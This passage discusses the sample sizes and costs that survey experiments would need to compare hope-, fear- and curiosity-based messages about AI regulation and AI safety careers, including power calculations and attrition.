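| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | about 1,200 | 0.11 |

Johanna found no significant difference between the effects of hope and fear on support for regulation, but she could easily have missed a difference of 0.10 or 0.15. Wilson could have expected to detect only a very large difference.

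A further question is whether advice helps curious people as much as it helps frightened people. Answering it means comparing the effect of advice after a warning with its effect after a puzzle. Each effect is a difference between two groups, so the random error is larger, and detecting a gap of 0.10 between the effects takes twice as many people in each group as a simple comparison does. That is about 3,140 people in each of four groups, or 12,560 altogether. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each person he recruited through Prolific, so recruiting that many at his rate would cost about $20,000. A longer survey would cost more, and so would replacing people who don't come back after a month. If three in ten dropped out, even a simple comparison would have to start with about 2,240 people in each group.

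Experiments need even larger groups to measure actions that require effort or money, because few people take such actions. If 2 percent of one group and 3 percent of another sent a letter, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

Paid participants also read to the end, so this experiment couldn't show which version attracts attention. To test that, a publisher could show each visitor one of the two versions at random, as Upworthy did with its headlines, and count how many clicked and how many finished the article.

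Neither method can measure how many people a message draws into research. If three in a thousand people went into AI safety after reading a puzzle, and two in a thousand did after reading a warning, detecting the difference would take about 39,000 people in each group and several years of waiting. It would be easier to ask people who already work in the field what first drew them to it, but this would miss everyone who read the same things and did something else.
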